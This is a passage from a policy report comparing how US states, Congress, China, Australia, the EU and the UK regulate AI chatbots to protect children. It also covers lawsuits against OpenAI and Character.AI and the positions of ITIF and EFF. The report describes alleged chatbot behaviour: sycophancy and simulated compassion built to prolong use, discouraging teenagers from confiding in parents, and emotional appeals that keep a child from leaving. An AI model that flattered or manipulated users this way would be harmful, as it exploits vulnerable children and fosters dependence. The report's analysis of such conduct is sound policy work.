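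A federal bill, the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), would apply much of California's approach nationwide. Senators John Curtis (R-Utah) and Adam Schiff (D-California) introduced it in June 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), it would require risk assessments, crisis protocols and annual independent audits with public summaries. It would also ban advertising to children and stop chatbots from mimicking emotions in ways that isolate children or foster unhealthy dependence. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

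### Lawsuits and federal investigations

States and families can also sue under older laws on dangerous products and misleading claims. In a product liability case, the plaintiff argues that a defective design or inadequate warning caused an injury. Some of these suits rely on strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless. A deception case is about what the company led customers to believe. A state can generally win one without showing that a chatbot injured a particular child, which is hard to prove when the child had other troubles. But a company can sometimes fix a deception by describing its product more honestly, without making it safer.

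Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, in the first state suit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June. Its claims include strict liability, gross negligence, public nuisance and deceptive practices, as Top Class Actions (2026) reports. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

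On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that users would trust it and keep using it longer, and then misled the public about its safety. Iowa's petition also accuses the company of failing to warn users properly or restrict minors' use (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends. Nebraska's suit comes closest to a design duty because it also invokes the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act (KVSH, 2026, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*).

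The states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to award penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want limits on self-improving AI models, which have little to do with children's use of chatbots. The states hope to follow the precedent of Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August, in which the company agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Those measures bound only Meta, which is a weakness of regulating through lawsuits.

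OpenAI makes a similar point in its defence, saying it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It also says that ChatGPT already has parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for teenagers, and that it gives users the more protective version when it is unsure of their age. The company says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

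Those figures suggest that most teenagers use ChatGPT moderately, but the lawsuits are mainly about those who don't. If 95% of teenagers averaged seven minutes a day, the other 5% could average more than two and a half hours and the overall average would still be about 15 minutes. OpenAI could address this concern better by publishing the full distribution of teenagers' daily use, which is the kind of disclosure that supporters of design duties want.

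The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has tried to get such information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they tested chatbots that act as companions, limited harm to minors and informed parents of the risks. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a broader consumer protection investigation, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

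The FTC has also proposed a much broader definition of deception. Under its draft policy of July 2026, developers probably mislead consumers if they steer a chatbot towards aims that users don't expect, unless they clearly disclose this. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the Supreme Court treats such steering as editing, which the First Amendment protects. He cites rulings on video games and social media platforms.

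He is arguing against the FTC's draft, but the same reasoning could be used against child-safety laws that control what a chatbot says. Limits on notifications or session length would probably be easier to defend, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. JCOTS thinks it is too early to tell whether companies will challenge state chatbot laws on these grounds.

### Vague standards, costs and audits

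Anyone can check whether a chatbot sends notifications or ends a session after an hour, but judging whether praise was disproportionate or a safety measure was reasonable is much harder. California's wording gives companies more leeway than New York's, since one flattering reply doesn't show that a company failed to take reasonable measures. But companies still need to know how much flattery the law allows.

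An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to issue regulations, at a "significant" one-off cost according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law has no such requirement, so courts may have to settle these terms case by case. Colorado's attorney general, by contrast, published draft rules for that state's chatbot law in August.

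Businesses also complained that the bill was too detailed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's obligations "overly prescriptive", and the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for startups. Rules that are precise enough to follow with confidence are usually more prescriptive, so it is difficult to give businesses both clarity and flexibility.

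The complaint about startups is stronger, because a risk assessment may cost nearly as much for a chatbot with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Delaying audits for smaller companies until 2032 relieves some of this burden, but it probably also exempts many companion apps, which did much worse than general-purpose chatbots in the study of mental health emergencies that JCOTS cites. A small company could also avoid most of the costs by excluding minors, since it would then only need to check ages and explain publicly how it did so.

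Auditors face a more basic difficulty, because nobody has established what level of flattery or attachment is safe for a child. Under Adam's Law, auditors report whether a company has adopted and followed compliant policies, and describe how it tested its safety measures. They can confirm that a crisis referral appears when a tester mentions suicide, but they have no agreed test of whether the chatbot makes children dependent over several months, and the law sets no passing score. A company could therefore pass its audit with a chatbot that harms some children.

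Better tests would need data on what happens to children who use chatbots in different ways. The incident reports that JCOTS proposes would help supply it. California will also collect complaints from the public, but its full audit reports will stay confidential. Outside researchers will see only summaries, which may not be detailed enough to show which safety measures work.

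## How China, Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom define the harm

American lawmakers mostly disagree about which chatbots or features to restrict. Governments elsewhere differ on the more basic question of what children need protection from. Each government's answer determines what its officials must prove and what they can order a company to do.

| Jurisdiction | The wrong | Main remedy | Position in early December 2026 |
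|---|---|---|---|
| China | Addiction and emotional dependence | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; time reminders; safety assessments | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Australia | Sexual, violent and self-harm material; under a new Act, also simulated intimacy that fosters dependence | Content safeguards or age checks; a general duty to prevent harm | Codes in force since 9 March 2026; Act passed on 25 November |
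| European Union | Exploiting a child's age in a way that causes significant harm | A ban on the practice, with large fines | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Duties to assess and reduce exposure | Covers some chatbots; ministers gained powers to go further in April 2026 |

### China: dependence as addiction

Chinese regulators treat emotional dependence on a chatbot much like addiction and expect companies to prevent it under state supervision. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for "human-like" AI services on 27 December 2025 (*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, 2025). Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion beyond China's earlier AI rules, which had concentrated on controlling content. Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April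 2026. They took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

The final measures cover fewer products than the draft, which applied to any service that simulated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people. That could have included nearly every chatbot. The final measures apply only if the emotional interaction is ongoing, and they exempt question-answering, education, work and customer-service tools that don't involve it. A homework helper without such interaction is therefore exempt, but a general-purpose chatbot that acts as a child's friend over time may be covered.

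The agencies made the final rules stricter for minors than the draft. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* reports that the draft would have allowed companionship services for minors with a guardian's consent. The final measures ban "virtual intimate relationships", such as virtual partners and virtual family members, for everyone under 18, even with a guardian's consent. Guardian consent now applies only to other human-like services, and only for children under 14.

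The full text, which a law firm translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also forbids companies to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. They may not flatter users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships. In addition, they must:

- identify minors and switch them to a special mode, with time limits and regular reminders of reality;
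- let parents receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending;
- remind users of any age to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use;
- warn users prominently that they are talking to AI if they show signs of excessive dependence;
- stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation to prevent it.

State media explained the ban on virtual partners partly in terms of schoolwork. *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary carried by the news site Huanqiu, warned that an always obliging partner wastes study time and weakens social skills, leaving children helpless when real relationships go wrong. It added that existing youth modes were often a formality that teenagers could easily bypass. The measures still encourage companies to develop human-like AI to care for children and keep older people company.

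Xin Yanyan, of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, gave a more psychological account of the harm in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026). In her view, a user who confides in a chatbot reveals emotional weaknesses that the chatbot can then use to keep the conversation going. She acknowledged that regulators still have to turn principles into design requirements that an auditor can check, and to decide how far a company should intervene in a user's emotional life.

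That second problem is serious because the measures depend on surveillance. A company cannot detect dependence or extreme distress without analysing intimate conversations, and it must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user is clearly at risk of suicide. The measures also ban content that endangers national security or violates "socialist core values", so Chinese companies must police political speech on the same companion chatbots that teenagers confide in.

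The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Officials have more leverage through their power to shut a service down. Companies must file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check these assessments and can refuse to list an app. The rules don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the rules probably don't apply to services offered from abroad.

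### Australia: from age-restricted material to dependence

Australia first regulated chatbots in the same way as pornography sites. In September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered six codes that industry associations had drafted. Her announcement, *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, described the target as "lawful but awful" material. It mentioned anecdotal reports of children as young as 10 talking to AI companions for up to five hours a day, but her main concern was that some of these conversations were sexual or encouraged self-harm.

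The duties depend on how risky a service is. Under the codes, which started on 9 March 2026, a companion chatbot must have suitable age checks unless it is unable to produce material such as sexually explicit content. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. ChatGPT and Copilot don't have to verify ages, but they need safeguards against sexual conversation and encouragement of self-harm, according to AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids*. A company that defies a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

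eSafety has so far changed companion services mainly by demanding information. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer. eSafety found that all four had relied mainly on users to state their own age. Only Character.AI directed users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators.

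Character.AI responded by introducing age checks for Australians and removing open chat for under-18s, while Chub AI left the country. Nomi promised further age checks. Chai put its companions behind a paid subscription, which might deter many children but doesn't verify users' ages. Two months after the codes began, eSafety issued a formal direction under them to a "nudify" service, which uses AI to make fake nude images, rather than to a companion chatbot (eSafety, 2026).

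A companion that is never sexual and always refers suicidal users to a helpline can comply with these codes and still make a child dependent. In October 2026 the government addressed this gap in its Digital Duty of Care Bill, which requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm instead of mainly removing bad material. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* cites a review that found the existing approach was no longer sufficient for the scale and complexity of online harm.

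Australia's lower house added a clause on chatbots, proposed by the independent member Kate Chaney. It covers chatbot output or behaviour that imitates emotional closeness and leads a child to depend on the chatbot "in place of human relationships", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The clause doesn't cover simulated affection alone or stop children from using chatbots. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call".

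Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026. A deal with the Greens raised the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Australians also gained a right to sue for damages. Neither account mentions a change to the chatbot clause, so it probably remains in the Act. The Act will replace the industry codes, which apply until their repeal takes effect.

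Critics disagree about whether the law goes too far or not far enough. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The US ambassador also objected to its "vaguely defined" harms. UTS (2026), an academic commentary on the September draft, found the duty too narrow because it focused on harmful content and conduct and was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or fundamental rights. The chatbot clause gives some support to both sides, because nobody has established how much time with a chatbot counts as dependence "in place of" human relationships, and the clause leaves out manipulative chatbots that do not simulate intimacy.

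### The European Union: exploiting a child's age

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as unacceptable and bans them outright. Under Article 5(1)(b), nobody may sell or use an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation if two further conditions hold:

- the system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour;
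- the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

Article 5(1)(a) also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

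Because of the word "effect", regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to distort children's behaviour. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, say that significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial and can build up over time. That matters for dependence, because each conversation may do little damage. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gave the example of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The danger in that case is obvious, but it is much harder to show that a chatbot, rather than loneliness or trouble at school, caused a teenager's decline.

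The threshold is high because the Act bans whatever Article 5 covers, and a low threshold could have outlawed any product that children find hard to stop using. European regulators can therefore do little about milder harm under Article 5, but they have other laws that are easier to apply. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million over failings that included the lack of an effective age check, without having to prove that the companion had hurt anyone.

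On 26 November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions, to call for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Children aged 13 to 15 could use them with a parent's consent. Officials would only need to know the child's age and whether a parent had agreed, without having to establish harm. But the resolution doesn't bind companies or member states. The Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws itself and has to ask the Commission to do so.

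### The United Kingdom: illegal and harmful content

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written mainly for services where people encounter what other people post. Its duties concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and content that is legal but harmful to children, such as pornography or the promotion of suicide. The Act does not fit chatbots well, because the company's own software produces the replies.

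Ofcom, the communications regulator, explained in December 2025 which chatbots the Act covers. According to RPC's summary, *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), the Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service where users interact with one another, searches the internet, or generates pornography. Many stand-alone chatbots do none of these things. These criteria have little to do with risk to children. The Act may not cover a companion chatbot that talks privately with one child, even though it covers a similar one built into a social network.

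The gap became prominent in early 2026, when Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that Ofcom could do so because Grok is built into X. In February the government announced that it would make the remaining chatbot providers protect users from illegal content. The House of Lords went further on 18 March, voting to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the existing regulatory system.

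Two UK Acts received royal assent on 29 April 2026. The Crime and Policing Act provides a way to bring chatbots under the illegal-content rules. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act focuses more on access. It lets ministers make rules on age verification and choose an age from 13 to 16 at which children can consent to online services using their data, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

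Much of this still depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to use the new powers to amend the Online Safety Act in this way. Britain can therefore regulate stand-alone chatbots faster than it could by passing another Act, but Parliament has not settled whether emotional dependence is itself a harm. Extending the illegal-content rules won't settle that question, because making a child fond of a chatbot isn't illegal.

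### UNICEF: protection as one right among several

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, starts from children's rights rather than a particular kind of harm. Its June 2026 policy brief, *When AI becomes a friend*, compares the rules of six jurisdictions as of May. UNICEF found that few had adopted measures specific to chatbots, and it called for rules that prevent harm rather than react to it. It would divide responsibility among governments, businesses, parents, teachers and communities.

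The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to protection from exploitation, to information, to privacy, and to a say in decisions that affect them. A government that thinks only about protection can easily damage the other rights. Barring under-18s from a chatbot may cut off a teenager who uses it to ask questions she cannot ask at home. Age checks may require her to hand over a face scan or identity document, and alerts to parents may expose what she wrote in confidence. In *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026), a statement released that month, UNICEF said AI was shaping childhood "for better and for worse".

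Judged this way, China's rules are strong on protection and weak on privacy. The Australian codes are less intrusive for ordinary chatbots, though Character.AI's response to eSafety's notices shows that demanding protection can quickly end access. All these governments have done less about children's participation. According to a joint statement published by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation (2026), children remain largely absent from national AI strategies.

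The rights approach doesn't determine how much privacy to give up for how much safety. The convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, but two governments could apply that principle in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about a ban. The rights approach is more useful as a check on proposed rules, because it makes legislators consider what children would lose under a restriction that protects them.

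### One sentence under four legal systems

Suppose a 14-year-old girl talks every night to a friendly character on a stand-alone companion app. One night she says she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely if she leaves. The conversation contains nothing sexual and no mention of self-harm. New York's law would probably treat the reply itself as a forbidden emotional appeal once it takes effect in January. Each of the four systems described here would require different facts.

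In China, the company could not offer her the character if it were a virtual boyfriend or sister. It is unclear whether the ban also covers a virtual friend, because its examples of intimate relationships are partners and relatives. At 14, she is just too old for the guardian-consent rule. If her message counts as a request to leave, the service has to stop promptly, and a reply that keeps her talking could break the exit rule even if she suffers no harm. Officials could order the company to correct the design and, if it refused, suspend the service.

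**Australia.** The reply doesn't breach the codes, because it contains no age-restricted material. Under the new Act, a regulator could argue that the chatbot simulates emotional intimacy, but one plea at bedtime would hardly prove that the chatbot fosters dependence in place of human relationships. The case would be much stronger if company records showed that such replies keep teenagers online late at night, or that the girl has stopped seeing her friends.

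**European Union.** A regulator could plausibly argue that the chatbot exploits a young teenager's desire to be needed and, if she stayed, that it changed her behaviour. Half an hour of lost sleep is not significant harm, so Article 5 would probably not apply. Months of lost sleep and isolation might qualify if the regulator could link them to the chatbot. If the Parliament's minimum age became law, the main question would be whether her parents had agreed to her using the app.

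**United Kingdom.** The app is probably outside the Online Safety Act if it has no search function, pornography or contact between users. Even if the Act covered the app, the reply would not be illegal or resemble the harmful content that the Act lists. The Act also covers other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, but Ofcom would need evidence about many children to use this category. Ministers could use their new powers to raise the age of data consent to 16. An app that relied on consent to process the girl's data would then need a parent's permission, but the chatbot could still tell her that it would be lonely.

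## The case for parental control and narrow rules

Many opponents of bans and broad mandates accept that chatbots have harmed some children, but object to putting every family under the same restrictions. They also expect adults to lose privacy and teenagers to lose useful tools. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the fullest version of this argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026). ITIF's funders include large technology companies.

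### ITIF's argument

Ambrose starts from the fact that families differ. A feature that harms one child may help another, and parents know how mature their child is and what the child uses the chatbot for. A two-hour daily limit might help a lonely 12-year-old but frustrate a 17-year-old who is learning to program.

She also argues that bans would take away something useful, since chatbots are available at night and when the adults around a child cannot handle a conversation about mental health. Shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. This shows a need, but ITIF only suggests that safe chatbots could help meet it.

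The argument from social media is less convincing. ITIF thinks legislators are reusing remedies that failed there, because children get round bans and time limits with second accounts or a friend's login, and most users ignore warning labels. But children can get round parental controls in much the same way.

ITIF also rejects comparisons with cigarettes, because all cigarettes are harmful whereas chatbots vary a great deal. That variation is a good reason not to ban all chatbots, but it gives weak grounds for opposing design rules, which can single out the worst products.

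Ambrose is least persuasive on sycophancy. She cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and she treats this preference as a reason to leave the feature alone. Supporters of design duties could cite the same study, because a child who prefers the flattering answer will not switch to a more honest chatbot. She is more persuasive when she says that sycophancy is hard to define in a statute.

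Ambrose also urges legislators not to rush. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which she cites, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots this year and describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". The state laws mostly differ without conflicting. For example, New York will bar chatbots from using personal information that a minor gave more than twelve hours earlier, while California requires memory to be off unless a parent turns it on. A company can obey both by applying the stricter rule everywhere, but then New York's legislature in effect decides how chatbots work for children in Idaho.

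### What ITIF would do instead

ITIF opposes mandatory age checks for all users, content restrictions, government time limits, and bans on companion chatbots or targeted advertising. It would still have legislators do quite a lot:

- **Child flag:** device operating systems would offer an optional setting that marks a user as a child. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content.
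- **Parental controls:** parents would get simple tools to limit time, rewards and sycophantic language.
- **Paid content:** companies would have to disclose when a reply contains sponsored material.
- **Suicide and self-harm:** companies would need crisis-referral protocols like those in California's SB 243. Chatbots not designed to handle these subjects safely would face extra restrictions on discussing them.
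- **Professional services:** mental-health chatbots would have to meet standards comparable to those for human therapists.
- **Abuse:** companions in roles like those of teachers, therapists or nurses would have similar obligations to report it.
- **Definitions:** laws would separate companions from general-purpose chatbots and exempt low-risk tools such as shopping assistants.

ITIF also wants more research, digital literacy teaching and voluntary industry standards.

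The restriction on discussing suicide is hard to reconcile with ITIF's general opposition to content rules, though Ambrose's reason for making the exception is understandable. The child flag would do little about emotional dependence, because it only blocks age-restricted material. McQue found that technology companies were seeking exemptions for some of their key products, so legislators have reason to check who benefits from each one.

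ITIF praises the definitions in the CHAT Act 2.0, a bill Senator Jon Husted introduced in July that sorts chatbots into three tiers by purpose. But ITIF opposes use limits and mandatory break reminders, and Senator Husted's office (2026) says the bill would impose both.

### The civil-liberties objection

Civil-liberties groups oppose many of the same bills, but they often distrust technology companies too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants the FTC to pursue deceptive AI products and enforce existing children's privacy law. In a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), it also asks Congress to limit what companies may do with adults' and children's chat logs.

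The Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) main objection is that a company can only treat minors differently if it knows which users are minors, so adults have to prove their age too. Unlike a bouncer, who looks at an identity card and hands it back, an online age-checking service may store a copy, and EFF points out that hackers have already breached several such services. Adults who want to ask anonymously about a disease, a crime or their sexuality may decide not to ask.

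Some bills say they don't require age checks. EFF replies that these bills would still make a company liable if it should have known a user was a minor, so a cautious company will check everyone. EFF seems right about large companies, which have the most to lose.

EFF also objects that minors have their own free-speech rights, including a right to receive information. It says federal courts have largely blocked state "age-appropriate design codes", laws that restrict how online services present themselves to children, citing California, Texas and Arkansas as examples. Texas is a poor example because the case EFF cites challenged a law requiring age checks on pornography sites, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 2025. Courts may therefore accept age checks for sexual material but still reject them for ordinary conversation.

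If a chatbot's output counts as speech, New York would probably have to show that its bans on flattery and personal opinions serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Otherwise, the state could regulate a chatbot's persona more like a feature of a toy. In the lawsuit over the 14-year-old in Florida who died after falling in love with a companion chatbot, Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

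Privacy and civil-rights groups are divided. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) welcomes a bill that EFF wants the Senate to reject. EPIC values the bill's limits on advertising, manipulative design and the use of children's data for AI training. Eight civil-rights and allied organisations complained that the Senate's bills lacked enforceable rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026).

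### The CHATBOT Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the main parental-control bill in April 2026 with two colleagues. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would treat two age groups differently:

- A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls.
- A teenager aged 13 to 17 would need a parent's verified consent to open an account. The parent could choose a family account or simply consent, in which case the company would lock most settings at their most protective level.

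With a family account, parents could limit their child's time on the chatbot, switch off notifications, rewards and purchases, and decide how long the chatbot stores what the child tells it. They could also read a full record of the child's conversations and receive an alert if the child tried to bypass the controls. Companies would have to close any minor's existing account that lacked the required family account or consent, and could not use minors' personal data to target advertising.

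The definitions leave gaps. The bill covers only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, so it might not apply to one built into a social media app. The consent rule for teenagers applies when they open an account, so it would not affect a chatbot they can use without one.

The version that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August adds rules on content. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The bill's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the America First Policy Institute, which seldom back the same bills.

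Many advocates of parental choice nevertheless oppose the CHATBOT Act because Congress would decide what the parental controls look like. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* warns that the bill would freeze product design and is vague about how companies should verify that an adult is a child's parent. The trade group CCIA says that the Senate bills "replace parental discretion with prescriptive federal mandates" (*Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety*, 2026). ITIF calls the act flawed but likes its emphasis on parents.

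EFF objects most to the record of conversations. It expects hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil cases to try to obtain these records. It also notes that no law requires a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book. EFF somewhat overstates how much monitoring the bill imposes on teenagers, since their parents could consent without opening a family account. But every company the bill covers would have to build the monitoring tools.

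### Children who cannot ask a parent

Parental control works badly for a child whose parent is the problem. ITIF raises this objection to the bill its own side favours most. It says young people ask chatbots about sexuality, health and relationships because they feel unable to raise these subjects at home, and that some parents do not want what is best for their child.

Suppose a 15-year-old lives alone with a father who hits her. Under the CHATBOT Act as introduced, a company that knew her age would have to notify him that she was trying to open an account. If he agreed and chose a family account, he could read whatever she wrote about him. The bill has no exception for such cases, but California's Adam's Law rules out notifying a parent about a suicidal child if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

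The number of children in this position is hard to estimate. Some British children in an Internet Matters survey used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, but a child can be isolated without being unsafe at home. A chatbot may also be a poor substitute for a helpline or a teacher. But a child who is afraid of being overheard may type what she would not say aloud, and legislators could protect her, with few drawbacks, by adding an exception like California's.

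### When parents do nothing

Supporters of legal duties on companies have a strong objection that this approach gives the most work to the families least able to do it. A parent has to know that the child uses a chatbot, find and understand the settings, and keep up as the product changes. Pew's survey suggests that some parents don't know their child uses a chatbot, and that Character.AI is more popular with teenagers in poorer households than in richer ones. Parents who work nights or read little English will get less out of a dashboard than those with time to study it.

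Much therefore depends on what happens to a child whose parents never touch the settings. Under ITIF's child flag, that child would not be flagged, so apps relying on the flag would treat her as an adult. Under the CHATBOT Act, a teenager whose parent ignored the request would get no account, and might well lie about her age to get one. Adam's Law gives her a chatbot with the protective settings already on, and a parent can relax them later.

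California's arrangement is the best of the three for this child. It also addresses most of ITIF's point about differences between families, because parents can choose something else. Its drawback, which EFF identifies, is that companies must either check ages or give adults the children's version.

### Congress and the states

The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety bills, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee sent four bills of its own to the full Senate, listed in its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

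| Bill | What it would do about chatbots | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act (House) | Require disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and crisis referrals | Sets a minimum, according to supporters |
| CHATBOT Act | Require parental consent and family accounts | As introduced, overrides only conflicting laws and allows stronger protection for children |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limit memory; ban advertising, notifications and rewards for minors | In its sponsor's August draft, leaves laws that are at least as protective |
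| Kids Online Safety Act | Impose a duty of care aimed at social media, games, messaging and video | As introduced, overrides only conflicting laws |
| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | Order a study and an action plan on AI toys | Sets no rules for companies that could displace state law |

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), as Senator Ed Markey brought it to the committee, has the most detailed rules on design. A chatbot would have to stop using what a minor had told it 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. Parents could extend these periods to at most 30 days. The draft would also ban the typing bubbles that make software look like a person composing a reply.

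Committee members disagreed over how long chatbots should be allowed to remember past conversations. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period, because a chatbot that remembers past lessons is better at teaching a language. Liu reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that unlimited memory was a risk to children. The committee adopted a modified version of Cruz's amendment and three other amendments. According to EPIC, the committee also removed families' right to sue.

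The House and Senate disagree mainly about social media. The House left out the Senate's duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the chambers planned to begin negotiating a compromise in the autumn.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether federal law should override state laws. The House package doesn't override state AI laws, although many Senate Republicans and technology companies want Congress to do so, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Even so, a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general feared that the package would limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

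Their suspicion goes back to 2025, when Cruz backed a moratorium on state AI laws. A revised version included an exception for child protection, but the consumer group Public Citizen responded in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* that the new text "fixes nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then tried an executive order. On 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The draft had to exempt otherwise lawful state protections for children, but the order has no such exemption for the lawsuits. The exemption also would not cover the kind of law that JCOTS recommends in Virginia, which would protect users of every age.

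Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington State's chatbot law, also said that national rules would be better for consistency, but that "we can't wait" (PYMNTS, *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors*, 2026). Yet a federal minimum would leave stricter state laws in force, so companies would have one more set of rules to follow and the fragmentation that the Future of Privacy Forum describes would remain. A federal maximum would end that fragmentation, but it could void much of Adam's Law before the first independent audits are due in 2029.

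## Does homework help from chatbots weaken independent reasoning?

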